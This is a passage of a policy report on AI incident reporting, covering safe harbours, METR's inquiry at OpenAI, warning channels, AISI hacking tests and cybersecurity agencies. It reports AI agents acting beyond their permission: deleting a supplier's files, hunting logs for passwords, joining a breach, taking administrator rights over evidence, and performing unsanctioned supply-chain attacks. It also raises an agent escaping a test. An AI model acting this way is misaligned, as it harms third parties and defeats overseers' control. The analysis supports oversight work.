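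### The case against protecting firms

A firm might report mainly to gain immunity. If every report brought protection, a developer's lawyers would send the authority a short account of anything that might cause trouble later. They might also include an embarrassing internal document in the report, hoping to keep it out of court. The authority would receive more reports, but many would contain as little information as possible.

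Victims could lose evidence they need. The supplier whose files the coding agent deleted has no access to the agent's logs, the firm's test plans or its earlier alarms. If the law protected all these records because the firm had reported promptly, the supplier would bear the losses from the firm's experiment.

The public would also learn less. Some of the companies that published accounts of their incidents in 2026 might have reported them confidentially instead if doing so had let them say that they had already told the right people. Litigation can also reveal facts, since the FTC can demand documents that no company would volunteer. A coalition of state attorneys general has demanded more openness from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*), and a broad safe harbour could leave such officials with no information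 they could require companies to disclose.

These are good objections to blanket immunity, but they are much weaker against a narrow safe harbour. GovAI recommends only a pilot, which is sensible because nobody has yet shown that legal protection would make AI developers more candid.

### A safe harbour with conditions

The deadline is the easiest condition to borrow from aviation. A developer would lose its protection if it reported an event more than ten days after it knew, or should have known, about it. The words "should have known" are important for AI because slow detection caused most of the delay in the case of the false tip. Under that wording, a firm that never searched its logs could not claim that the ten days had not started.

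The law should also withhold protection from deliberate or reckless conduct, concealment, and repeats of a failure that the firm had not fixed. "Reckless" is vague, and a cautious lawyer will put less trust in any protection that depends on it, so the law could give examples, such as running an agent with internet access after learning that its monitor did not work.

The protection the firm gets in return should also be limited. It could escape a fine but would still have to fix the problem and compensate anyone it harmed. As in the 2022 cyber law, the report would be inadmissible in court, but the logs would remain available. The authority would publish a summary of each case after a fixed period, omitting the firm's name where practical.

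The waiver of fines would not cover incidents that seriously harm outsiders. Firms should have to report those anyway, so the government doesn't need to offer immunity to learn about them. Without the waiver, though, it may never hear about near misses and minor incidents.

| Event in 2026 | Would the waiver apply? |
|---|---|
| Irregular activity at OpenAI in May | Yes, if OpenAI had reported it within ten days |
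| Breach of Hugging Face | No, because of the harm to another company |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | Arguable: Anthropic reported it nine days after finding it, but perhaps should have found it sooner |
| Visa applications in August | Doubtful if anyone at Anthropic had already noticed the one in May |
| Breach of the Australian Medicare portal | No, because OpenAI waited a month |

The waiver would have covered very little of what happened, so it would have reduced accountability only slightly. Its value would depend almost entirely on whether it produced reports like the missing one from May, which a two- or three-year pilot could test.

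### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

A firm has to make the first inquiries into its own incident, but in serious cases an outside investigator should then take over. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach is the best-documented attempt at this so far (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, agreed with OpenAI on seven questions on 29 July. They spent six days at its offices over three visits, spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth and published their report on 26 August. METR took no fee, but to investigate this one incident the team used roughly $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models free of charge, equal to 4 per cent of the US center's annual budget.

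The investigators' access improved because they measured what was missing. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' work, selected by its own staff. The investigators picked random messages from the agents' message board and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it, but they couldn't do so for most messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and found that the transcripts covered only about 30 per cent of the activity. It then supplied almost 1,200 transcripts from a simple search, which raised coverage to a little over 90 per cent. Anyone investigating from files a company has chosen should run a check like this before drawing conclusions.

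The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the team had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. The model made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. Copies of the same model had also joined the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. A public investigator would do better to use models from more than one developer and run them on computers that the company under investigation does not control.

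Restarts of the agents' software had already wiped parts of many transcripts. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights on the system that held it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board much, but an order to preserve evidence in the first few hours would have left less doubt.

The inquiry's greatest weakness was its scope. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, and the agreement excluded questions about how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had spread, and whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. A regulator or a victim would ask these questions first. The inquiry produced a good account of what the agents did, but it was not meant to judge the company.

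OpenAI could also remove any non-public information except the broad terms of the inquiry. Wijk and colleagues say they noted any cut that was important to their conclusions. They also admit that they worried a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their findings and deserve credit for disclosing this problem, which an investigator with a legal right of entry would not have.

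METR's terms with Anthropic have varied just as much. Anthropic could veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it redacted nothing. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. Both reviews depended on what Anthropic was willing to allow, though neither concerned an incident.

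### Boards that investigate accidents

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American air crashes to find their probable cause and recommend changes. It can step in without being invited, demand documents and testimony, and examine the wreckage. Airlines and manufacturers contribute their experts, but the board keeps out lawyers who represent claimants or insurers, and it writes the analysis alone. Victims who sue for damages can generally use the facts its investigators gather, but they have to prove fault themselves because the board's conclusions are inadmissible in those lawsuits.

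The nearest American equivalent in cybersecurity was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022 under an executive order. Its members came from government and industry. The board could not compel anyone to cooperate, but in 2024 it blamed avoidable errors at Microsoft for a Chinese intrusion into officials' email. In January 2025 the department dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies.

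| | METR at OpenAI | National Transportation Safety Board | Cyber Safety Review Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Agreement with the company | Statute | Executive order |
| Evidence | What OpenAI agreed to provide | Can compel it | What companies agreed to provide |
| Control of the published text | OpenAI could redact non-public information | The board | The board and its department |
| Time taken | Four weeks | Often a year or more | Several months |
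| Main weakness | Could not judge the company's conduct | Slow | The department could dismiss everyone |

AI needs an investigative body with the transport board's powers that works at closer to METR's speed. Serious incidents are still rare enough for a small permanent staff to handle, hiring specialists in model behaviour for each case. The staff would need the power to obtain logs, question employees and run the model involved. METR could not run the model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. Investigators could publish an initial account of the facts within a month or two and report on the causes later.

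The board should be separate from the AI safety institute. Otherwise, if the institute tested a model before release and missed the problem, it would have to investigate its own test. Congress made the transport board fully independent of the Department of Transportation because an honest account of a crash may have to criticise the regulator. Statutory protection has limits, though, and President Trump dismissed a transport board member, Alvin Brown, in 2025 despite the members' fixed five-year terms.

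Outside investigators may need legal protection too. Bot Mutiny's summary says the FTC plans to send demands to third-party AI organisations, but doesn't name them. METR gave OpenAI a private report with over a hundred passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed METR to publish thirty of them. If regulators could demand private documents like that one, companies would probably show later investigators less. The law could protect an investigator's notes and drafts while leaving the company's own records open to regulators.

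### Protecting employees who report

A company's report contains only what its managers know and choose to disclose, and an employee may know more. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a serious danger. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and to keep employees who use it informed about what happens to their complaints.

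But the law covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must also have reason to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or breaking this law. An engineer on another team who saw the coding agent delete the supplier's files would not be covered. California's general whistleblower law might protect the engineer, but only if the engineer reasonably believed that somebody had broken a law.

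The European Union's whistleblower directive protects more people, covering contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. It has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It also protects some people who go public after the authorities have failed to act. But protection depends on a suspected breach of the Act, and the Act may not apply to a model in internal testing.

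Few of the 2026 incidents clearly broke an AI law or threatened a catastrophe, so rules like these would have left many potential witnesses unsure whether they were protected. It would be simpler to protect anyone who honestly reports an event on the official list of reportable acts, whether or not it turns out to be a violation. The law should also void any contract term that forbids such a report. In 2024 OpenAI dropped exit agreements under which departing staff who criticised the company could have lost their shares.

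The institute should be one of the places where employees can safely report concerns, since its staff would understand a complaint about a faulty monitor faster than most officials would. In Britain, workers get stronger protection when they take a concern to a "prescribed person", one of a list of bodies set by ministers, so ministers should make sure the institute is on that list.

Employees who report their own mistakes need separate protection. The engineer who accidentally connected a test to the internet is probably the best witness to how it happened, and has the most to fear. Aviation's waiver binds the FAA but not the pilot's employer, and many airlines have made separate agreements with unions and the FAA to fill that gap. Where staff have no union, a government could offer the safe harbour only to firms that promise not to dismiss staff for honest mistakes they report promptly.

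## Passing warnings to firms, the public and other governments

Information that firms and employees report in confidence does little good until it reaches people who can act on it. In the case of the coding agent that used a stray password, those people include the supplier, other developers, companies that use such agents, ministers and perhaps other governments. They need different details, and some should not have every detail, so the institute will usually have to write several versions of the warning.

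### From a report to a warning

The institute's staff would first check the report by reading the agent's logs, repeating the repair job on a closed network, and then giving the same job to other developers' agents. If only one agent looks for passwords, its developer needs advice and the rest of the industry can probably be told later, but if most of the agents do it, the warning is urgent. Developers rarely get to test one another's unreleased models, so the institute may be the only body that can find out how widespread the behaviour is.

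*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests over the summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

Checking can take weeks, which is too long if an agent is still active on somebody's network. In that case the institute can send a short notice marked as unconfirmed and correct it later.

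The institute then removes secrets, such as the supplier's name, the address of its server and anything about the model that a competitor could copy. It can easily remove too much. A warning that "AI agents may behave unexpectedly" reveals no secrets, but no engineer could act on it. The institute has to keep the fact that the agent searched old logs for passwords, so that other firms know where to look.

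Most security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol to control how widely a warning is shared. The protocol is a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. The sender chooses the label, and a recipient who wants to share the warning more widely than the label allows has to ask the sender first.

| Label | Who may see it | What the institute might send about the coding agent |
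|---|---|---|
| Red | Only the people who receive it | The supplier's name and the weakness in its server, to the supplier and the national cybersecurity agency |
| Amber+Strict | The recipient's organisation, where staff need to know | The repair job that set off the behaviour, to other developers' safety teams |
| Amber | The recipient's organisation and its clients, where they need to know | Signs that the agent has been on a server, to hosting companies |
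| Green | The wider community, but not the public | The monitoring rule that caught the agent, to companies that use coding agents |
| Clear | Anyone | Advice to delete passwords from old logs |

The labels have no legal force. A court can still order a recipient to produce a red document, and a freedom-of-information law may apply to an amber one. The protocol works mainly because anyone who ignores a label risks not being sent the next warning. Cautious senders tend to choose labels that are too strict, so the institute should review each label after a few weeks, when the supplier has probably fixed its server.

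The institute should ask recipients of a warning whether they found the same behaviour and what they changed. It should also tell the firm that made the original report what happened as a result, because a safety team that never hears back will find it harder to persuade the firm's lawyers to approve the next report.

### What developers tell one another

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange warnings under their March 2025 agreement, which covers three categories of information:

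- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who is behind them and how they work.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make weapons, hacking or acting autonomously.

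The agreement also lists nine permitted uses. A company that learns of a jailbreak of a rival's model can use the information to test its own model, generate training data that fixes the same weakness or prepare for an attack, but not to improve its products in general. The Forum kept the scope narrow so that the exchange would involve the people who build the safeguards. This seems sensible, because people soon stop reading a channel that carries too much.

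But the coding agent doesn't fit these categories well. Nobody attacked the model, so there was no threat. "Capabilities of concern" includes autonomy, but the developer already knew that the agent could use a password. The new information is about what the agent tends to do without being asked. A cautious lawyer might decide that the agreement doesn't cover this case. After the incidents of 2026, the Forum should add a fourth category for unsanctioned behaviour.

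Little is known about how members use the agreement. The Forum has not published how many warnings members have shared, how quickly they arrived or how often recipients acted on them. Even rough figures would help an institute judge whether to join the exchange or build its own.

The jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found in Anthropic's Fable 5 shows why a Forum member might hesitate to share a vulnerability. Both companies are members, and a jailbreak is a vulnerability under the agreement. The warning reached the US government and led to the June export controls, though it isn't publicly known whether it went through the Forum.

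The Forum's membership also has gaps. Its list of members in May did not include any Chinese developer or SpaceX, which signed the White House accord on auditors in September. The Forum says it is working to bring in other frontier companies and explore sharing information with governments.

### An ISAC and a clearinghouse

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, proposed an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI that would carry warnings beyond the developers to critical infrastructure operators. Firms in a sector such as banking or electricity use ISACs to exchange information about threats. The Department of Homeland Security would lead the AI ISAC, working with the US center and the national cyber director's office.

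An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI could warn a power company that uses coding agents, which the Frontier Model Forum's agreement does not cover. But power companies and banks already have ISACs, and few of them will want to join another. The AI body might do better to employ a small staff who understand models and send its warnings through the existing centres. Its members would also need legal protection, and the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 may expire too soon to provide it.

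The executive order of June 2026 created a separate channel for flaws in ordinary software. Crowell's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the Treasury had a month to set up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". Through it, AI companies and infrastructure operators would voluntarily work together to scan software for flaws, confirm that the flaws are real and coordinate the distribution of patches.

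Suppose a model scans a water company's billing software and finds a way to read customers' records. The clearinghouse would confirm the flaw, since models also report flaws that don't exist, and work with the software's maker on a patch. Ideally, every company that uses the software would get the patch before an attacker learned of the flaw.

A clearinghouse is useful because there are so many flaws. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. A small utility can't install patches at that rate and needs somebody to tell it which ones to install first. A central list of unpatched flaws would be extremely valuable to a thief, so the clearinghouse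 should delete the details of each flaw as soon as it can.

| Channel | Main participants | What it carries | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six developers | Flaws in models, threats to them, dangerous capabilities | Companies that use the models; developers outside the Forum |
| Proposed AI ISAC | Critical infrastructure companies | Threats involving AI | Failures that have nothing to do with security |
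| Treasury clearinghouse | AI companies and infrastructure operators | Flaws in ordinary software, and patches | Misbehaving agents |

### What an institute adds

A government institute can run the same test on several developers' models, draw on secret intelligence, and warn developers that don't belong to the Forum.

Firms may also find a warning more believable from an institute than from a competitor. A developer has some reason to suspect a competitor's motives for calling its model unsafe, particularly shortly before a launch, but less reason to suspect an institute, because it has no products to sell.

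Rivalry limits what firms will share, even when they trust the channel. If a developer finds that its unreleased model can help design a pathogen, every other developer should know, but sharing the finding reveals how far the firm's research has got. An institute could pass on the warning without naming the source. Other developers may still guess which firm it was, because there are so few leading ones, but they would learn less about its research than if the firm had briefed them directly.

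Competition law is a further limit. It generally lets competitors exchange technical information about safety, but it forbids them to fix prices or, in many cases, to agree on launch dates. If five developers found a flaw common to all their models and agreed to hold back new releases for a month, they could face an antitrust case, however good their reasons. Their legal risk would be much lower if the institute warned each of them and each decided alone whether to delay. A government that wants to let firms agree on a delay should write an exemption into law, because an institute's encouragement may not protect them in court.

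### Reports to the public and ministers

The UK AI Security Institute's broadest public warning is its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 for policymakers, industry leaders and the public. It draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems. The best models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks, for example, had risen from about one in ten in early 2024 to about half. The report also described progress on safeguards. Testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined, but they needed about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

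A report like this works best for describing slow changes. It combines results from many systems, so the institute can show a trend without singling out any one firm, and a minister can use the report to plan a budget. But it goes out of date quickly. A reader who relied on the hacking figures in the autumn of 2026 would have badly underestimated how well the newest models could hack.

Some trends also reach the public late. The AI Security Institute's 2025 figure for how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones at hacking came from what it called internal evaluations. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the institute did not publicly assess the gap until 2026. Companies could have used the figure to plan their defences in 2025, and it seems unlikely to have helped attackers.

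The institute now publishes urgent results separately. On 1 December AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, in every completed run without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had failed every time. A model first beat The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended network, in April. Zero Energy has stronger security and no deliberately built way in.

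Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, while the institute puts the median cost at $168. The models had an easier task because their safeguards against cyber misuse were off, no security team was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave them extra access at the start. The result is strong evidence of what the models can do, but it doesn't show that a member of the public could use them to break into a well-defended company.

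The NCSC, which the institute had consulted when building its harder test networks, published a companion article the same day, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* summarises the NCSC's advice as exposing less to the internet and patching within hours. This is a good division of labour because the institute knows what the model did, while the NCSC has far more experience of telling people such as hospital IT managers what to change.

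### Alarm, misuse and embarrassment

Press coverage sometimes leaves out an institute's caveats. The headline *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the time of the fastest run and omits the safeguards, although the summary published with the article mentions them. An institute can reduce this problem by leading with the typical result and putting the main limitation in the title of its own publication. After the April test, the AI Security Institute used wording that a journalist would find hard to exaggerate, concluding that Mythos Preview could "at least" attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network.

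Judging how early to warn is harder. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform hacking within months. By late September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. At the start of November, when Horne warned of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents, experts still had not seen a matching increase in exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

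The June warning looks reasonable now, though a rise in AI-assisted attacks is not quite the same as a rise in attacks overall. For several months, a sceptic could have called it a false alarm. Agencies have to accept that risk, because a warning issued after the damage is too late. They can make early warnings easier to judge by saying what they expect to see and by when. The November article was more practical than most, because the NCSC explained that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with widely available tools.

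Publishing may also help attackers, because a criminal who reads about Zero Energy learns which models are worth stealing or jailbreaking. But criminals can learn this by testing the models themselves, while most of the companies at risk would never run such a test. The danger comes mainly from publishing the method, such as the prompts that brought out the model's full ability or the steps of an attack that works on real software. An institute can publish the result and the test conditions and keep the method under a stricter label.

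The public result also helps defenders to plan. The institute had published another finding about GPT-6 Astra on 28 September. If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind, counting from that date, one with similar hacking skills could appear between late January and late April 2027. This is a rough guess, and the institute has cautioned that its measurement of the gap does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the latest jumps. Even so, an estimated date could lead a company to replace an old server sooner. If it knew only that the danger was growing, it might wait until the next financial year.

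Firms have their own reasons to dislike publication. In September, the AI Security Institute reported in "GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations" that the model did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI presumably did not welcome the finding, yet by December the institute was reporting on a newer OpenAI model, so the company did not cut off access in response. One case is not much evidence, but it counts against the fear that institutes will lose access if they publish unfavourable findings.

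An institute treats firms more fairly if it tests them all. So far AISI has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, and a reader could easily conclude that no other firm's models are as dangerous. AISI says it expects to test other laboratories' models. An institute should also let a firm see a draft, correct mistakes and ask for secrets to be removed, but should not let it veto the conclusion. If the institute finds an exploitable flaw, it should give the firm a fixed period to repair it before publication.

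Ministers need to hear about a serious result before the newspapers do, along with the decision it calls for and the deadline for making it. The institute should tell them when it will publish, and a delay should require a written reason. Otherwise a minister embarrassed by a result, perhaps because the government has just bought the model, could keep postponing publication.

### The lattice-cryptography results

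On 30 November 2026, Anthropic gave the public an unusually complicated warning by publishing four papers on lattice cryptography by an internal Claude model. This kind of encryption relies on the difficulty of finding particular points in a grid with hundreds of dimensions. Governments are adopting it because they expect it to withstand quantum computers, which could break much of the encryption in use today. A flaw in it could affect banks, hospitals and armies at once.

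The Record reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) that one paper described a new attack and the other three supported the security of some kinds of lattice systems. The attack is a quasi-polynomial-time quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices. "Quasi-polynomial" describes how fast the work grows as the problem gets bigger. For a problem of size 1,000, an exponential method might take 2^1000 steps, or about 10^301, while a quasi-polynomial method might take 1,000^(log₂ 1,000) steps, or about 10^30. These figures are not estimates of the speed of Anthropic's attack, but the difference between them shows why cryptographers would take such a result seriously even if nobody could use it yet.

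The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the American standards for exchanging secret keys and signing documents (*Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, 2026). But the panel expected the attack to improve, and advised organisations to keep moving to the new encryption. NIST, which publishes ML-KEM and ML-DSA, said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and was still confident in both standards.

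Much of this went well. The panel's assessment is dated November, and Anthropic published on the last day of that month, so the panel almost certainly saw the papers in advance. People who read about the attack could therefore find out straight away whether to worry. The proofs are in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, so readers didn't have to rely on Anthropic's claim that they were correct. The panel also answered whether organisations should stop adopting the new encryption. This mattered because an organisation that panicked and kept its old encryption would have been less safe.

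The timing was confusing, however, because in the same week American officials urged a faster switch to the new encryption. They cited other, unpublished discoveries about the cryptography now in use, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's NCSC had to confirm that the two matters were separate, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Anyone who skimmed the headlines could have thought that Anthropic had broken today's encryption, or that NIST's reassurance also covered the unpublished discoveries. Agencies could prevent some of this confusion by giving each warning a reference number, as they already do for software flaws, and quoting it in every later statement.

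The two warnings also required different amounts of trust. Cryptographers could check Anthropic's papers line by line, but companies had to act on the unpublished discoveries without knowing what they were. Secrecy may well be right when a flaw affects systems everyone still uses. But a secret warning works only if the agency has a record of being right, so the agency has good reason to publish the details later, once they are harmless.

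Cryptographers and a standards agency gave the public verdicts, and they know far more about lattices than a team of AI testers does. When a model finds something dangerous in a specialised field, the institute may help most by getting the finding to the right experts before it becomes public. It could keep a list of such experts ready, with security clearances for those who need them.

### Warnings between institutes

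The national institutes have had an international network since November 2024. Britain coordinates it, and members use it mainly to compare testing methods and run joint tests. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". At their first meeting, the members promised to share research, evaluation results and technical tools "as appropriate", which lets each member decide what is appropriate.

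*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a way for the British and American institutes, which have the best access to developers, to decide what to share with the network of institutes. Under this proposal, an institute asks whether the information might contain a company's secrets, and whether a leak would help someone build more capable models or threaten national security. If the answer to both is no, the institute should share the information. If either answer is clearly yes, it should generally withhold the information from the network, but might share it with a trusted ally. Uncertain cases depend on national priorities.

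| Share by default | Judge case by case | Withhold from the network |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons on running an institute | Early research results | Detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |
| Standards for evaluation and risk management | Results of tests before release, once the model is out | The same results before the model is out |
| Testing software, such as Inspect | Results of tests after release | Access to unreleased models |
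| Definitions of an AI incident | Risk estimates and forecasts; detailed test methods | Model weights and other company secrets |

Thurnherr gives several reasons for institutes to share as much as they safely can. Agreeing on methods spares companies from conflicting demands and makes it harder for developers to seek out the weakest standards. Sharing also keeps small institutes from repeating one another's work, although if every institute copied the British tests, they would all copy the tests' mistakes.

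Under this sorting, Thurnherr would withhold the finding that a model is very good at hacking until the model is released, but other governments most need to know before then, while they can still patch their systems. An institute could get around this by sending the advice without the evidence. It might tell other members to expect much better hacking tools within weeks and to patch certain systems first, without saying which company's model prompted the warning.

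Thurnherr suggests that less detailed versions of incident reports could also go to the network. For example, the institute could tell every member the same day that coding agents search old logs for passwords, because this reveals no company's secrets. It would not share the supplier's identity or the weakness in its server.

The paper treats Britain and the United States as partners with similar access. This was reasonable in early 2025, but in September 2026 the White House asked developers to hold new models back from the British. The UK institute may increasingly need warnings from the United States and have less to offer in return. A written agreement between the two on urgent warnings would help it more than another promise to share "as appropriate".

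### Alerts between the United States and China

The United States has also proposed exchanging warnings with a rival, China. On 20 September 2026, after talks in New York with Vice Premier He Lifeng, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the proposal left out chip export controls, which are much harder for the two countries to agree on.

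Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington, and both governments said they had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) describes a new dialogue on "super intelligence" as part of the same agreement.

In November Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that the two sides also expected to compare ways of testing models before release (Reuters, also published in The Straits Times as *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent instead emphasised an agreement that humans should be involved in any major military action (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions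 should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). It isn't clear whether the channel is working yet. The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

The best reason for governments to have a channel for warning each other is to prevent misunderstanding. If an American developer's agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese electricity company, Chinese engineers would see an intruder on an American address deleting its traces, and their government would have to decide whether the United States had attacked it. A prompt message explaining that the intruder had escaped from a private company's test, and that the company was shutting it down, could prevent a dangerous response. For much the same reason, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to notify each other of certain accidents with nuclear weapons.

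The Chinese government might not believe the message, since a real attacker could send the same one. American officials could support it with details that only the operator would know, such as when the agent will stop or which accounts it has used, but they would worry about revealing how the agent got in. Under Thurnherr's sorting, even allied institutes would not normally receive a detailed incident report, so an alert to China would have to be short. It could name the affected systems, say whether the danger was over and give a telephone number.

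After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Because the two countries are still competing, each will be tempted to report only incidents that the other has already noticed. A narrow rule would be harder to evade than a general promise of openness. For example, each government could promise to notify the other within 24 hours of learning that an agent from its territory had entered a system in the other country.

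Even a government that sincerely wants to share warnings can pass on only what it knows. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese power company and the break-in took as long to come to light as the false tip in Philadelphia did, US officials would have nothing to send through the channel when it was needed.

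## What the record of national cybersecurity agencies shows

National cybersecurity agencies have years of experience with jobs that AI safety institutes are only starting, such as warning companies, collecting reports and persuading firms to take steps that nobody can order them to take. Auditors and researchers have measured some of the results, but many of the published figures come from the agencies themselves or from companies that sell security products.

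### Four agencies and their hosts

| Agency | Host | Main gain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's NCSC | GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency | Secret intelligence about attackers | Has to earn the trust of people wary of spies |
| America's CISA | Department of Homeland Security | A civilian body that companies can deal with openly | Depends on other agencies for much of its intelligence |
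| Germany's BSI | Interior ministry | Legal powers over operators of critical services | Shares a minister with the police and domestic intelligence |
| France's ANSSI | A secretariat under the prime minister | Authority across ministries, separate from the spy agencies | Has to obtain intelligence from those agencies |

Britain formed the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in 2016 by merging three existing bodies and adding a fourth body's work on critical infrastructure, so that companies and the public had a single place to go for advice. *UK Active Cyber Defence* (Stevens, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) quotes its first head, Ciaran Martin, on the aim of turning "the secret into something useable in the open". The NCSC cannot make anyone use its services. Stevens and colleagues conclude that it has to rely on partnership and public reporting, especially because it is part of GCHQ, an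 intelligence agency.

In the US, CISA can give binding orders to federal civilian agencies but mostly has to persuade everyone else. It has also been easy to weaken, and lost about a third of its staff in 2025. Germany's BSI supervises thousands of companies. Critics have long worried that the interior ministry, which oversees the BSI, wants software flaws repaired to protect the public but also left open for the police to use. The BSI's leadership is also exposed to politics. The interior minister removed its president in 2022 over alleged links to Russia that an internal inquiry did not substantiate. France's ANSSI avoids the conflict over software flaws because France separates cyber defence from espionage.

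Nobody seems to have shown that one of these arrangements leads to fewer successful attacks than another. The four countries face different attackers and have different laws, so comparing them fairly would be very hard. Studies of single activities are more useful.

### A public list of flaws that attackers use

CISA's best-measured activity is its list of known exploited vulnerabilities, which it started in November 2021. A flaw goes on the list if it has an official identification number, if CISA has evidence that attackers are trying to exploit it, and if a remedy exists. Companies need help choosing what to repair first because tens of thousands of new flaws appear each year, and CISA estimated that attackers were using fewer than 4 per cent of all known flaws. Federal agencies had to fix each listed flaw by a deadline, usually between one week and six months, but anyone else could treat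 the list as advice.

In *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, Edwards (2024) used data on more than a million organisations to measure how quickly they repaired listed flaws. Edwards works for Bitsight, which scans the internet and sells security ratings. Half of the listed flaws were gone within 174 days of detection, compared with 621 days for other flaws.

Much of that gap arises because listed flaws tend to be more severe. Nearly 60 per cent of the listed flaws in the sample were critical, the highest severity rating, compared with 30 per cent of the others. Among flaws of the same severity, Edwards found that organisations fixed critical ones 2.6 times as fast if they were on the list and high-severity ones 1.8 times as fast, but fixed medium ones at almost the same speed either way. Even these comparisons may overstate the list's effect, because a flaw that attackers are using also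 gets attention from the press and from the product's maker.

Comparing federal agencies with other organisations is a better test, since both groups see the same list but only the agencies have to fix the flaws on it. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed 53.6 per cent in time and other organisations fixed 34.2 per cent. Across all deadlines, the agencies' advantage was about 15 percentage points. Some of this gap could be due to size, as Edwards also found that larger organisations fix flaws faster. The scans covered only about a fifth of the list and could not detect flaws inside an organisation's network. But the result is consistent with *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026), which found that regulated sectors such as healthcare and telecommunications fixed critical flaws faster.

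CISA similarly credits its list with significantly speeding up federal repairs, according to SecurityWeek's *Faster Patching Pace Validates CISA's KEV Catalog Initiative*. The independent evidence supports a more modest claim, that a list with a binding deadline helps but nearly half of the most urgent flaws are still unrepaired when the deadline passes.

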